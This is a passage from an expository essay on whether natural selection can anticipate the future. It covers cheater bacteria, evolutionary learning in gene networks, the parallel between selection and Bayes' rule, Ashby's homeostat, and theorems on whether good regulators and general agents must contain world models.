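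A simple calculation shows how the extinctions could happen. Suppose a cheater is twice as likely as a cooperator to become a spore, and the total number of spores is proportional to the cooperators' share of the group. If cheaters start at 10% of the population, they make up more than 99% after ten cycles. By then a group produces less than 1% of the spores that cooperators alone would have made, yet a cheater is still twice as likely as a cooperator to become a spore.

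These experiments show that selection can destroy a population, but not that it often does so in nature. Fiegna and Velicer kept their populations closed, so no cooperators could arrive from elsewhere after a crash, yet many of the mixtures survived. Wild cases would be hard to recognise because no members of the population would be left to study. Yudkowsky guesses that diseases have often evolved to extinction by killing their hosts too quickly to spread, but says he doesn't know whether anyone has observed this happening.

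Single genes can have the same effect. A segregation distorter is a gene that gets into more than half of a carrier's offspring. Yudkowsky describes one on the male sex chromosome of some mice that makes all of a carrier's offspring male carriers. The best-studied distorter in house mice, the t-haplotype, is on an ordinary chromosome, so his example is more reliable as a model than as a description of real mice. In the model, if 1% of males carry the gene and they mate as often as other males, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers doubles every generation. After ten generations, about 91% of males are carriers, and fewer than one in twenty of the offspring that generation fathers will be female. Even then, a carrier leaves twice as many sons as a non-carrier.

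A gene can also harm a species by removing variation that the species does not need yet. Yudkowsky imagines a sexual species in which a gene for perfect DNA copying appears. Most mutations are harmful, so the gene's bearers have healthier offspring. They lose little by producing no useful mutations, because they can acquire those of other individuals through mating. The gene spreads to the whole species. When an ice age arrives ten thousand years later, the species has no new variation with which to adapt. Real species still mutate, and Williams treated their mutation rates as the lowest that selection can reach against opposing pressures. If so, this reserve of variation exists because perfect copying is hard to achieve.

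### Does selection have a goal?

People often describe evolution as an agent, with Mother Nature "choosing" the best traits and "discarding" the worst, as Veit (2021) notes in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha asks when such language is justified. According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha defends treating organisms as if they had goals, but thinks that treating natural selection itself this way often goes too far.

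We can sensibly say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself from herbivores, even though it has no thoughts about them. Its spines, roots and waxy skin all evolved because they contributed to the same thing, the fitness of the cactus. Okasha calls this unity of purpose, and he thinks that organisms usually have it. When an organism lacks it, we can no longer sensibly say that the organism has goals. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of the cell that release energy) prevent the plant from making pollen. Mitochondria generally pass to the next generation through seeds, so these genes spread just as well without pollen. We cannot call sterility the plant's goal, though we might call it the goal of the mitochondrial genes.

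For selection as a whole to resemble an agent, it would have to reliably bring something about. The obvious candidate is higher fitness. Okasha examined the best-known attempts to prove that selection maximises fitness, including Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes and Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem, and concluded that theory does not justify the general claim. The models that support it rely on assumptions that do not always hold. The cheating bacteria are a simple example of how the claim can fail. In every cycle, the fitter strain becomes more common and the average number of spores per cell falls.

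Wilson doubts that agency depends so heavily on unity of purpose, since people have conflicting aims and still count as agents. This is a fair objection about organisms, but it does little to show that selection is an agent. A person can weigh conflicting aims in one brain, whereas selection makes foxes better at catching rabbits and rabbits better at escaping foxes without any part of the process comparing the two results. Members of a missionary religion may want a particular future and compete with religions whose members want different ones, but the competition itself has no goal.

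### Organisms that predict

In his essay *Evolution Sees!*, Tim Tyler objects to the idea that evolution is blind. He grants that it began that way, but animals later evolved eyes and then brains, whose main function is to predict the consequences of possible actions. When a female uses her brain to choose a mate, her predictions help determine which genes reach the next generation, so selection now involves foresight. Engineers have since introduced foresight into variation by designing new things with a purpose in mind. Tyler concludes that it makes no sense to call humans the product of blind selection when their ancestors' intelligent choices largely shaped them.

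Dawkins agrees with more of this than his metaphor of the blind watchmaker might suggest. According to Reason, he said in the Kistler talk that evolution had given humans an entirely new capacity to look into the future. He thought people could use language to plan for distant futures, whereas selection can optimise only for the near term. He and Tyler therefore differ mainly over whether human planning counts as part of the evolutionary process.

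Tyler is right that planning by organisms can change the course of evolution. The dinosaurs could do nothing about the asteroid, but people who saw one coming could devote a large part of the world's resources to stopping it. He also has a good answer to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued that even scientists proceed blindly when they go beyond what they already know. Tyler replies that this redefines blindness as any lack of knowledge, and that being unable to see the far side of the moon does not make astronomers blind. A chemist who tries a compound because she expects it to work is using foresight, even if it fails.

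He is less convincing when he argues that evolution as a whole should predict well because large groups usually predict better than individuals. Group predictions are useful only if something combines them and acts on the result. A squirrel's hoard depends on what winters are usually like, and even a billion hoards provide no forecast of the next ice age. Governments and markets can combine predictions, but most evolving populations have no way to do this.

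Tyler also considers the narrower claim that only the abstract process of variation and selection is blind. He dismisses it as trivially true and says nobody defends it. The claim still matters because it shows where foresight has to enter. A breeder can act on what she expects in two centuries by changing which variants are fitter today. But the one-step rule will not favour her for being right unless being right also affects who leaves more copies in the meantime.

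Suppose the threatened plants were a crop and some farmers foresaw the fungus. They could sow slightly more seed from the plants with the protective trait, cancelling its 1% disadvantage and keeping it at 10% for all 200 generations. The population would then survive because of their foresight. But these farmers would have slightly smaller harvests than neighbours who made no preparations and would be saved anyway. If smaller harvests left them with fewer heirs or imitators, the habit of preparing would decline in the same way as the trait. In the Kistler talk, Dawkins suggested changing the rules so that individuals profit from behaving altruistically. In this case, the neighbours might pay the farmers who preserve the trait.

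## The view that selection can learn from the past what the future will reward

Nothing in the history of the threatened plants had prepared them for the fungus. But many of the challenges a lineage faces are more familiar, because droughts return and new predators hunt much as old ones did. The computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry think this lets selection do more than its critics allow. In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), they draw on learning theory, which explains how a system that improves in small steps can use past experience to do well later, and suggest that evolution can do the same.

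A program that learns to read handwritten digits starts with a set of labelled examples, called the training set. Its makers then test it on digits written by other people. If it does well, it has generalised. It can do this without having seen the new digits because one person's sevens look much like another's. A program overfits if it memorises details of the training examples, such as smudges, and does worse on new digits as a result. It underfits if it misses the pattern even in the training examples.

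For a lineage, the training examples are the environments its ancestors lived in. Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016) argue in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* that a structure favoured for its past benefits can also be useful in future environments, if past and future environments have something in common. They offer this as the answer to an apparent paradox, that selection can't favour a structure for benefits it has not yet produced, while favouring it for benefits it has already produced doesn't look like preparation for anything new. Learning systems, they write, find regularities that stay the same over time and do not really "see the future" either.

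A lineage also needs somewhere to store such regularities. Genes switch one another on and off, and these connections can record which traits go together even while the traits change. If each gene instead controlled one trait independently, adapting to a new environment would overwrite the adaptations to the previous one.

### How a gene network can generalise

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, tested this idea by simulating a lineage of imaginary insects. Each insect inherits one set of numbers for how active each gene is in the embryo, and another for how strongly each gene turns the others up or down. As the insect develops, these interactions change the embryonic pattern of activity into an adult pattern, and selection acts only on the adult.

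The adult has four body features, such as antennae, front wings and a tail, and four on-off traits determine each one. Only two of the sixteen combinations for a feature are ever useful. Front wings, for example, need the first two traits on and the last two off, while an insect without front wings needs the reverse.

Each environment is represented by a target insect. Fitness measures how closely an adult matches that target, from 0 if every trait is wrong to 1 for a perfect match. Four features allow sixteen possible targets, but the researchers set aside half as mirror images of the others. The lineage encountered three of the remaining eight in rotation and never encountered the other five.

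Mutations make small changes to a gene's activity in the embryo and, less often, much smaller changes to the connections between genes. A mutant replaces its parent if its adult form is closer to the current target, and otherwise disappears. A network's future usefulness doesn't affect whether it survives. The simulation also has no rival lineages for selection to choose between, whereas a later experiment with *Pseudomonas* bacteria did.

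To find out what a network had stored, the researchers froze its connections, generated 5,000 random embryos and counted the kinds of adult they became. A network that has generalised turns random embryos into insects from the class of eight, including some that selection has never favoured.

This can happen because some relations between traits never change. The first two wing traits are on together in some targets and off together in the rest, so a connection that makes them agree is useful for every target. A connection between a wing trait and a tail trait may help with one target and hurt with the next.

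The results depended heavily on how often the target changed, but no rate of change led to the whole class. When the target changed every two generations, the lineage settled on a single compromise insect that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every four million generations, in a run of 24 million, the network produced only the first target. Both outcomes are forms of underfitting. At 40,000 generations per target, the network produced all three past targets and, rarely, three new members of the class.

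The problem at intermediate rates was overfitting. Because three is an odd number, any two features can't match in exactly half of three targets, as they do across all eight. The lineage's history therefore contained correlations that existed only because of which three environments it had encountered. In a run where the target changed every 20,000 generations, the network's fit to both the past targets and the whole class improved at first. Then its fit to the past targets kept improving while its fit to the class got worse, even though selection kept only mutations that were beneficial at the time.

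Kouvaris and colleagues tried two remedies from machine learning. One was to add a little random noise to the target in every generation, which makes weak, accidental correlations harder to pick up. This helped slightly but only delayed the overfitting.

The other remedy was to penalize connections, which are a burden on real cells because they require regulatory proteins. The effect depends on how the penalty is calculated. If it depends on the square of a connection's strength, weakening a connection from 1 to 0.9 reduces the penalty by 0.19, while removing one of strength 0.1 reduces it by only 0.01. Strong connections therefore shrink and weak ones remain. If the penalty is proportional to strength, either change reduces it by 0.1, and a weak connection disappears if its benefit is smaller than its penalty.

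The squared cost stopped the fit to the whole class from getting worse, and the proportional cost made it perfect. After encountering three targets, the network that had evolved with the proportional cost produced all eight in the class, including one that the networks that had evolved with noise or the squared cost could not produce. Insects with this network also adapted faster to new targets when the researchers held the connections fixed and let only the embryonic activity evolve.

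Selection favoured the sparse network because it worked well at the time and incurred only a small penalty for its connections. Its later usefulness was a side effect, so the result is compatible with everything Williams said about selection. But the side effect depended on the penalty suiting the environments. The researchers had built their targets from independent features, and a penalty on connections favours networks that treat features as independent. If two features had depended on each other a little, the penalty might have removed that dependence from the network. The size of the penalty also mattered. It was 0.22 in the main run, and at 0.4 the network stored nothing useful. Kouvaris and colleagues accept that such biases need to suit the problem, in evolution as in machine learning.

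Kounios and colleagues obtained a similar result without building separate features into the environment. They simulated 100 genes whose traits affected one another's value, so a lineage could get stuck with a combination that no small change would improve. When each gene controlled one trait, evolution failed to find the best combination in 1,000 attempts. With a highly evolved gene network, it succeeded from all 1,000 random starting points. The combinations where lineages got stuck shared features with better ones, and the network had evolved to reflect those features. They acknowledge that evolution would have nothing to learn in a truly random landscape, where good combinations have nothing in common.

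### Selection and Bayes' rule

A more general argument for evolution as learning starts from the rule for selection itself. Bayes' rule describes how to change the probability of a hypothesis after an observation:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ mean likelihood

The likelihood is the probability of what was observed under the hypothesis, and the mean covers all the hypotheses, weighted by their old probabilities. This rule has the same form as the rule for selection, with probabilities in place of shares and likelihoods in place of fitness values. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed the match independently.

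Suppose that 25% of the plants in a field have broad leaves and the rest have narrow ones. In a wet year, a broad-leaved plant leaves eight offspring and a narrow-leaved plant leaves four. In a dry year, a broad-leaved plant leaves two and a narrow-leaved plant leaves six. The average plant leaves five offspring in a wet year, so after one wet year the broad-leaved share is 0.25 × 8 ÷ 5, or 40%. A dry year then reduces it to 18%.

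Suppose a farmer is unsure about the local climate. She gives a probability of 25% to the hypothesis that 80% of years are wet, and 75% to the hypothesis that 40% are. After a wet year, the probability of the wetter climate rises to 0.25 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. If a dry year follows, it falls to 18%. Her numbers match the plants' because each offspring count is ten times the corresponding likelihood, and the ten cancels.

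Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, concludes that natural selection is Bayesian inference, and so such inference is not confined to human minds. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, finds the correspondence between the two useful but thinks that so far it amounts to little more than matching labels.

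Frank's doubt seems justified where fitness depends on the rest of the population. Harper notes that Bayes' rule is the special case in which fitness does not depend on it. Rain does not become more likely because more farmers expect it, but a cheating bacterium does well only while there are cooperators to exploit. In Bayesian terms, the spread of cheaters towards 100% of a population looks like growing confidence in a hypothesis, yet the population may be close to extinction.

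The match also leaves out mutation. Selection alone can't bring back a lost variant, just as Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (Akyıldız, 2017) examines what happens when mutation is added. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) explains that selection with mutation resembles tracking a hidden state that can change between observations. Mutation keeps some probability on possibilities that past evidence had nearly ruled out.

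Even where the match is exact, the population provides a predictive model, like the barometer readings, but not a causal one. The shares in the field record how well each type has done, but not why. Suppose that every broad-leaved plant also has shallow roots, because the genes for the two traits are next to each other and the plants reproduce without sex. The shares would be the same whether the leaves or the roots caused the difference in success, so the farmer could not learn by counting plants what would happen if she trimmed the leaves.

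Iacovacci instead interprets every mutation as a natural experiment. If a broad-leaved plant has an offspring with narrower leaves and the same roots, the parent serves as the control, and the difference in their success measures the effect of the leaves. Mutations happen whether or not they would be useful, so they are roughly like the random assignment of patients in a medical trial. He develops the theory for organisms that have one set of genes, reproduce without sex, live in a constant environment and do not affect one another's success.

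This shows that selection responds to the effects of changes, not only to correlations. But these are changes to the organism, so they don't show what would happen if someone irrigated the field. Each experiment is also unreliable, since chance eliminates most useful mutations while they are rare. And when a harmful variant dies out, the evidence that it was harmful disappears from the population with it, leaving the variants that worked.

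### Bacteria that prepare for the next change

Tagkopoulos and colleagues reported in 2008 that the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* switches on its genes for living without oxygen when its surroundings get warmer. Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2009 that it makes proteins for using the sugar maltose while still growing on lactose, another sugar. Omer, Mazzarisi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary learning of microbial populations in partially predictable environments*, cite both as cases of microbes adapting to the order in which conditions usually appear. A mammal's gut is both warm and low in oxygen, so warmth is a useful signal to a bacterium that has just been swallowed. In a warm flask with plenty of air, the same response would prepare the cell for an oxygen shortage that would not occur.

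Omer and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such preparation might evolve. A cell has a limited amount of protein for using nutrients. It grows fastest if all this protein suits the present nutrient, but then it loses time when the nutrient changes. Strains that divide this protein differently compete through repeated cycles in which they use up one nutrient and then face another. A new strain can take over if, on average, it would use up its nutrients faster than the resident strain.

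The model predicts that evolution will divide the reserve protein in proportion to the probability of each possible next nutrient. If lactose follows glucose 70% of the time and maltose follows it 30% of the time, the evolved cell will hold 70% of its reserve for lactose and 30% for maltose while growing on glucose. Preparing only for lactose would be worse, because the delay grows very long as the reserve for a nutrient approaches zero. The part of the average delay that depends on the split is 0.61 times the cell's adjustment time for a 70:30 reserve, 0.69 times for an even one and 1.39 times for one that is 99% lactose protein.

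This happens without any cell calculating anything. The reserve is still a predictive model, since anyone who measured it could estimate which nutrient was likely to come next. But that estimate would be wrong if cells grew faster on some nutrients than on others, because the reserve reflects how much growth each nutrient supported as well as how often it appeared. For example, if two nutrients are equally likely to come next and cells grow twice as fast on one of them, the cells evolve to devote two-thirds of the reserve to that one. This case is also idealised. It assumes that mutations can produce any allocation and that all the cells in a strain share the same one, so real bacteria may match the probabilities less closely.

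The preparations in these examples are for changes that a lineage has been through many times. Selection is much less able to maintain preparations for rarer events. Suppose a preparation reduces its carriers' offspring by 1% in every generation and benefits only them. If the event comes every ten generations, carriers must do about 11% better than others during the event to make up for the loss. If it comes every thousand generations, they must do about 23,000 times better. Unless the loss per generation is almost zero, selection will preserve a preparation for such rare events only if they kill nearly everyone who lacks it.

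### How human prediction compares

Kounios and colleagues, who defend this view, accept that selection can learn in this way only if the future shares some underlying structure with the past, though the future need not repeat it. *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016), the University of Southampton's announcement of Watson's work, says that evolution has the potential to anticipate what future environments will require "in the same way that learning systems do". If so, evolution can also be misled in the same way. In every generation before the fungus arrived, the plants with the protective trait left fewer offspring, so learning more accurately from that record would only have removed the trait faster.

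People also rely on the past to predict the future. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse assumes that gravity will work next year as it did last year, and David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no amount of experience can prove such an assumption. So extrapolating from the past can't be what distinguishes human prediction from selection.

Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, argues that learning also differs from evolution in being "sighted", because a learner has access to a target and can use its errors to correct its next attempt. Evolution by mutation and selection is blind, because mutations occur without information about what selection will favour. Human creativity lies in between, because the brain can imagine possible targets in unfamiliar territory and direct its attempts towards them.

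The distinction is clear for single mutations, but less so for the insects in Kouvaris's simulation. Their mutations were random, but their evolved networks turned most of them into bodies that had worked before or new combinations of parts that had. Dietrich sets aside interactions between evolution and development to compare the basic mechanisms, but one of these interactions allows a lineage to generalise. An evolved network can therefore make useful variants more likely, although selection still can't favour any of them until the new environment arrives.

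People can compare the options before then. They can also learn from events that never affected their ancestors' reproduction. A farmer can read about a fungus in another country and protect her crop before the fungus arrives, whereas selection on her plants can depend only on what has happened to them and their ancestors. Foresight and selection therefore seem to differ greatly in what evidence is available and when it can be used, even though both depend on the future resembling the past in some way.

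People can predict the effects of actions that nobody has tried, but it is less clear that this makes them different in kind from selection. Engineers can estimate how far a push would move an asteroid before anyone has pushed it. They rely on regularities learned from other moving objects, just as the insects' networks relied on regularities from earlier targets. But the engineers can use what they know to compare pushing the asteroid with leaving it alone, and choose whichever leads to the future they want.

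## Whether reaching distant outcomes requires a model of the world

In the late 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that reached a set outcome without comparing options in advance. His homeostat had four linked units, each with a needle that moved in response to currents from the others. When a needle strayed too far from the centre, a switch changed that unit's connections to another of 25 settings, and kept changing them until the needle stayed near the centre. Ashby had taken the settings from a table of random numbers. His book *Design for a Brain* describes how he disturbed the machine, for instance by reversing a connection or joining two needles with a rod, and how it switched settings until it was stable again.

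The homeostat's four switches allowed 25^4, or 390,625, combinations, and nothing in the machine indicated which would work. It controlled its needles, in that it brought them back from many starting points and after disturbances that nobody had prepared it for. It had no foresight, since it changed a setting only after a needle had strayed. It resembles selection more than a thermostat does, because it changed settings at random and kept whatever worked.

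This method needs quick results. If one combination in twenty is stable, random trials take twenty attempts on average, or about a minute at three seconds each. If it took 200 years to find out whether each attempt had worked, the search would take about 4,000 years. A failed attempt also has to leave the machine able to try again, which is the case when a needle reaches the end of its range but not when a lineage dies out.

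### What the good regulator theorem proves

Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant later claimed that anyone who wants to regulate a system well must model it, which seems to leave little room for blind trial (Conant and Ashby, 1970, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*). They thought this requirement also applied to the brain. They considered it primitive to correct errors only after they occur. A cow produces more heat if its blood cools, but it mostly relies on nerves in the skin that detect cold air before the blood has cooled.

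A greenhouse shows what their theorem covers. Suppose that half the nights are frosty and half are mild, and that the greenhouse has a heater. It stays at 15°C on a frosty night with the heater on, and on a mild night with the heater off. The wrong setting makes it 5°C on a frosty night and 25°C on a mild one. Conant and Ashby measured success by how little the outcome varies, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

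where *p* is the probability of an outcome and the sum covers all the outcomes. If the outcome is always the same, the entropy is zero. If the gardener is careful on mild nights but forgets the heater on one frosty night in ten, the greenhouse is at 5°C on 5% of all nights, and the entropy is about 0.29 bits.

Conant and Ashby's proof starts with a regulator that has made the entropy of outcomes as low as possible. Suppose it sometimes takes different actions in the same conditions, and these lead to different outcomes. Making the more common outcome even more common would lower the entropy further, which is impossible. All the actions it takes in given conditions must therefore have the same result, so it can drop all but one of them without raising the entropy. It then follows a rule that gives exactly one action for each state of the system, such as "on" for frost and "off" for mild weather.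 Conant and Ashby count a regulator that follows such a rule as a model of the system.

This is much weaker than their title. If a greenhouse is so well insulated that it stays at 15°C whether or not the heater is on, a gardener who never turns the heater on is an optimal regulator, and "always off" counts as a model of the weather. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects to the theorem for this reason. A gardener who tosses a coin every night does equally well there, but she is not a model even in Conant and Ashby's sense, because the weather doesn't determine her actions. Conant and Ashby conceded that such regulators exist and called them unnecessarily complex. So the proof doesn't cover *every* good regulator, and it shows only that those it covers can act consistently.

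John Wentworth made a similar complaint in *Fixing the good regulator theorem* (2021), a post on the forum LessWrong. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* quotes his remark that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen in mathematics. Wentworth called the claim "simply false" if "model" has its usual sense of something built by working out a system's structure from limited information. One of his readers quoted the mathematician John Baez, who got stuck on the paper's notation, found its hypotheses and conclusion unclear, and worked out his own version of what it might be meant to prove.

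The same reader objected to entropy as a measure of success. If streets tend to fill with rubbish, a regulator that does nothing may achieve a perfectly uniform outcome, with rubbish everywhere. This is a fair warning about the word "good", but the problem is easier to fix than the weak definition of a model, because Wentworth and others in the discussion showed how to turn many other goals into goals about entropy.

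Control theory has a more rigorous result, the internal model principle. It applies to linear systems whose rules don't change and whose disturbances are of a known type. A controller needs a part that adds up past errors to cancel a steady draught completely and keep doing so if the details of the system vary a little. To cancel a regular vibration, it needs a part that oscillates at the same frequency. In each case, the controller contains a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Most ecosystems are non-linear, and Ruffini (2025) notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that no equally general version exists for non-linear systems without further assumptions.

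Ruffini offers a broader theorem that uses a weaker definition of a model. Under this definition, a regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator would shorten the shortest possible description of the world. If the regulator makes the world's output much simpler than it would otherwise be, the two are unlikely to share only a little information. But shared information may be useless for prediction. A key, for example, shares a great deal of information with its lock but can't predict what the lock will do.

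### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, though in a different sense. In their setup, an agent and its environment affect each other in steps, and an observer chooses a set of good states. The agent regulates well if, from some starting conditions, the two together never leave the good states. They show that the observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently, and acting in ways that, according to those beliefs, keep its goal satisfied.

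Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C, in a room that warms by one degree a minute with the heating on and cools at the same rate with it off. Once the thermostat is running, the room is always at 19°C or 20°C just after it sets the heating to "on", and at 20°C or 21°C just after it sets it to "off". The observer can treat each pair of temperatures as what the thermostat believes in that setting. If the sensor reads 21°C while the heating is on, the thermostat switches to "off", and the belief for "off" fits the new reading. The theorem guarantees that some such interpretation exists for any good regulator, including a homeostat that has settled.

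The theorem also guarantees a model for a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, roughly that the door is somewhere from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues contrast this with a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose actions depend on what she has learned. They accept that the doorstop's model is trivial, and they do not think their theorem implies that engineers should start by building a model. The observer chooses the agent, the goal and the interpretation, but the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

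A theorem must require more than one success to rule out doorstops. Wentworth's repair of the older theorem does this by requiring a system to store information before it knows which task it will face, according to a reader's summary that he called "good enough". Similarly, a student who hasn't seen the exam question has to learn the subject instead of memorising one answer. If every difference in the world would change the best answer to some possible question, an optimal student must remember everything her lessons revealed about the world.

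### Doing well after the world changes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask what it would take for an agent to keep its regret low after many different changes to its environment. Regret is the amount by which an agent's expected score falls short of the best possible score.

Suppose a sailor checks a barometer every morning and decides whether to go out. Going out earns 1 in calm weather and loses 3 in a storm, while staying in harbour earns nothing, so she should go out whenever the chance of a storm is below 25%. An experimenter who can cause storms, and who tells the sailor the chance that she will cause one, can work out the natural chance of a storm by watching the sailor's decisions. If a 1-in-16 chance is just enough to keep an optimal sailor in harbour, the natural chance must be 20%, because 1/16 + 15/16 × 0.2 = 0.25.

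The sailor can also push the barometer's needle. If she still does as well as possible, she must be ignoring the needle whenever she knows that someone has pushed it, so her policy treats the needle as a sign of storms and not a cause. A merely predictive model would not be enough to produce this policy.

Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, someone who knows the best policy after every change in a large set can reconstruct the causal links and probabilities for everything that affects the score. The set includes fixing a variable, shifting it, and making such changes at random. If the policies are only close to optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. When the regret (the shortfall from the optimal expected score) is small, the error grows in proportion to it. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model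 is enough to find policies with low regret.

"Almost all" excludes some finely balanced cases. For instance, if a variable changes how much the weather fluctuates but not the average payoff from any decision, the sailor has no reason to respond to it, so nothing about it can be learned from her policy. The theorem also assumes that the decision does not affect the conditions that determine the score, just as a sailor does not affect storms. Finally, it assumes that the best policy depends on the environment, which rules out the insulated greenhouse.

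### Many goals with many steps

The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because an agent can keep checking the world instead. Richens and colleagues tested how far an agent can get without a model when it has to pursue many goals in one environment. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

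Each goal the agent receives may consist of several steps in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and it may allow alternatives. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest alternative. The failure rate, *d*, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent. If *d* is 0.1, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent on every goal up to depth *n*.

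Theorem 1 states that anyone who can see what such an agent does when given different goals can estimate the probability *P* that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The error in this estimate satisfies

error ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) )

for any depth greater than one. If *P* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Even a poor agent has to encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. With *d* at 0.9, the bound reaches 0.07 at depth 1,001.

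The proof infers probabilities from an agent's bets. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes and the agent will push it ten times. Its first action commits it to aiming for either at most *r* openings or more than *r*. The chance of at most two openings is about 38%, and the chance of at most three is about 65%, so an optimal agent bets on "more than *r*" when *r* is two and "at most *r*" when *r* is three. Someone who sees this switch can infer that the door opens on roughly three pushes in ten. A less than optimal agent may switch at a slightly different point, so its bets give a less precise estimate.

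Richens and colleagues also tried recovering models from simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell as the agents became capable of longer goals. The theorem and the experiment show that a model can be recovered from how an agent behaves, but not that the agent uses a model to plan.

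Theorem 2 covers agents that are optimal only for the immediate result of their next action. Nobody can recover even partial information about any single probability from such an agent's policy. For example, an agent choosing between two buttons that can turn on a light needs to know only which works more often. It will press the same button whether the two work 99% and 1% of the time or 51% and 50%.

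A goal's depth is measured in steps rather than years, so its distance in time doesn't determine whether reaching it requires a model. An agent that acts at random will eventually reach any given state without a model if every state is reachable from every other, but this may take a very long time. Suppose a corridor has twenty doors, each with two handles, one of which opens the door while the other sends the walker back to the start. A walker who knows the right handles gets through in twenty tries, while one who chooses at random needs about two million on average. A model therefore makes much more difference when there is a deadline.

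*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose some of their actions at random and cannot fully see the state of the world. The preprint requires *d* to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin to choose between two bets may succeed half as often as the best agent while revealing nothing. Its guarantee is also weaker, allowing an error of up to about 0.12 at depth 101 when *P* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.1.

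Oddly, as Cifuentes points out, the extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. An agent can then achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, it might not need to know anything about the hidden states. Cifuentes also notes that the theorem might be false if slow success were penalised. In his proof, wandering at random is an optimal way to reach each goal once the agent has chosen which bet to take, which would not be true if time mattered.

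### What the theorems imply for a lineage

None of these papers applies its theorem to a lineage under selection, so any such application is an inference from the theorem's conditions. The first difficulty is that Theorem 1 concerns agents that can pursue any goal they are given. A beetle lineage can't be told to become twice as large in a thousand generations. Dog breeders come closer to assigning such goals, and they have bred both Great Danes and Chihuahuas from the same ancestral species. But a breeder does this by choosing which dogs breed in each generation. If her goal requires an intermediate form that looks like a step backwards, she has to recognise that it is needed and keep breeding from it, so the model that guides the lineage is hers.

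The failure rate is another obstacle, because it limits how often an agent fails across all its goals, counted from the beginning, and a lineage's survival so far is a different kind of evidence. Suppose that 1,024 lineages each face ten changes of environment, with a 50% chance of surviving each one. On average, one lineage survives all ten, but its chance of surviving the next change is still 50%. Someone who looked only at survivors might credit them with knowledge of the world when they had just been lucky.

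Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent can return from any state and that the environment's rules stay the same. But extinction is permanent, and prey and parasites evolve, so the theorem doesn't apply to lineages, though this doesn't show that lineages can do without models.

Theorem 2 is a closer match, because the one-step rule favours whichever variant leaves more copies now, much as the agent with the buttons presses the one that works more often. The theorem shows that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes without predictive information about later consequences, but it doesn't rule out such information. A lineage may contain it, as the bacteria's protein reserves do, and the shares of different variants in a population can match the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give.

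Persistence looks more demanding under Richens and Everitt's theorem, which requires only one goal. If a lineage could survive almost as well as possible after every change in a large set, and the best traits depended on the change, its responses would encode a causal model. The proof doesn't strictly cover this case, because organisms alter the conditions they live in, but the argument probably carries over in part. The simulated insects described earlier are at least consistent with it, since their gene networks could produce bodies for new environments only after storing information about which traits belonged together.

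But a lineage can persist without meeting that standard. It can have a trait that works in almost any conditions. Once formed, a bacterial spore has a tough coat that protects it from heat, drying and many chemicals without any information about which of them is coming. Like the doorstop, it works by staying the same. A lineage can also adapt after the change, as the homeostat did. Its traits may then closely reflect the new environment, but the information came from individuals that lived and died in that environment. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns the full set of policies an agent arrives at, so it doesn't imply that the lineage had the information beforehand.

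The theorems are more informative about things that can steer towards many different distant outcomes. Hanson predicts that competition will eventually produce units that care about the distant future and plan for it effectively. If such a unit could reliably pursue any of many long, multi-step goals, it would need an accurate model of how its actions change the world, at least in environments like those of Theorem 1. The theorem holds however the agent came to be, so blind selection could produce an agent that contains such a model without anyone designing it. Richens and colleagues suggest that this may have happened in animals, which often have to succeed at a new task on the first attempt because failure could kill them.

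A unit like this could still be badly wrong about rare events. If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, Theorem 1's bound on the error, at depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. The agent could do very well on goals with a hundred steps while its behaviour was consistent with the action carrying no risk. Estimating the risk to within 10% of its true value would require goals of about 222,000 steps, in a world whose rules stayed the same throughout.

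## Whether selection among lineages can favour benefits that arrive later

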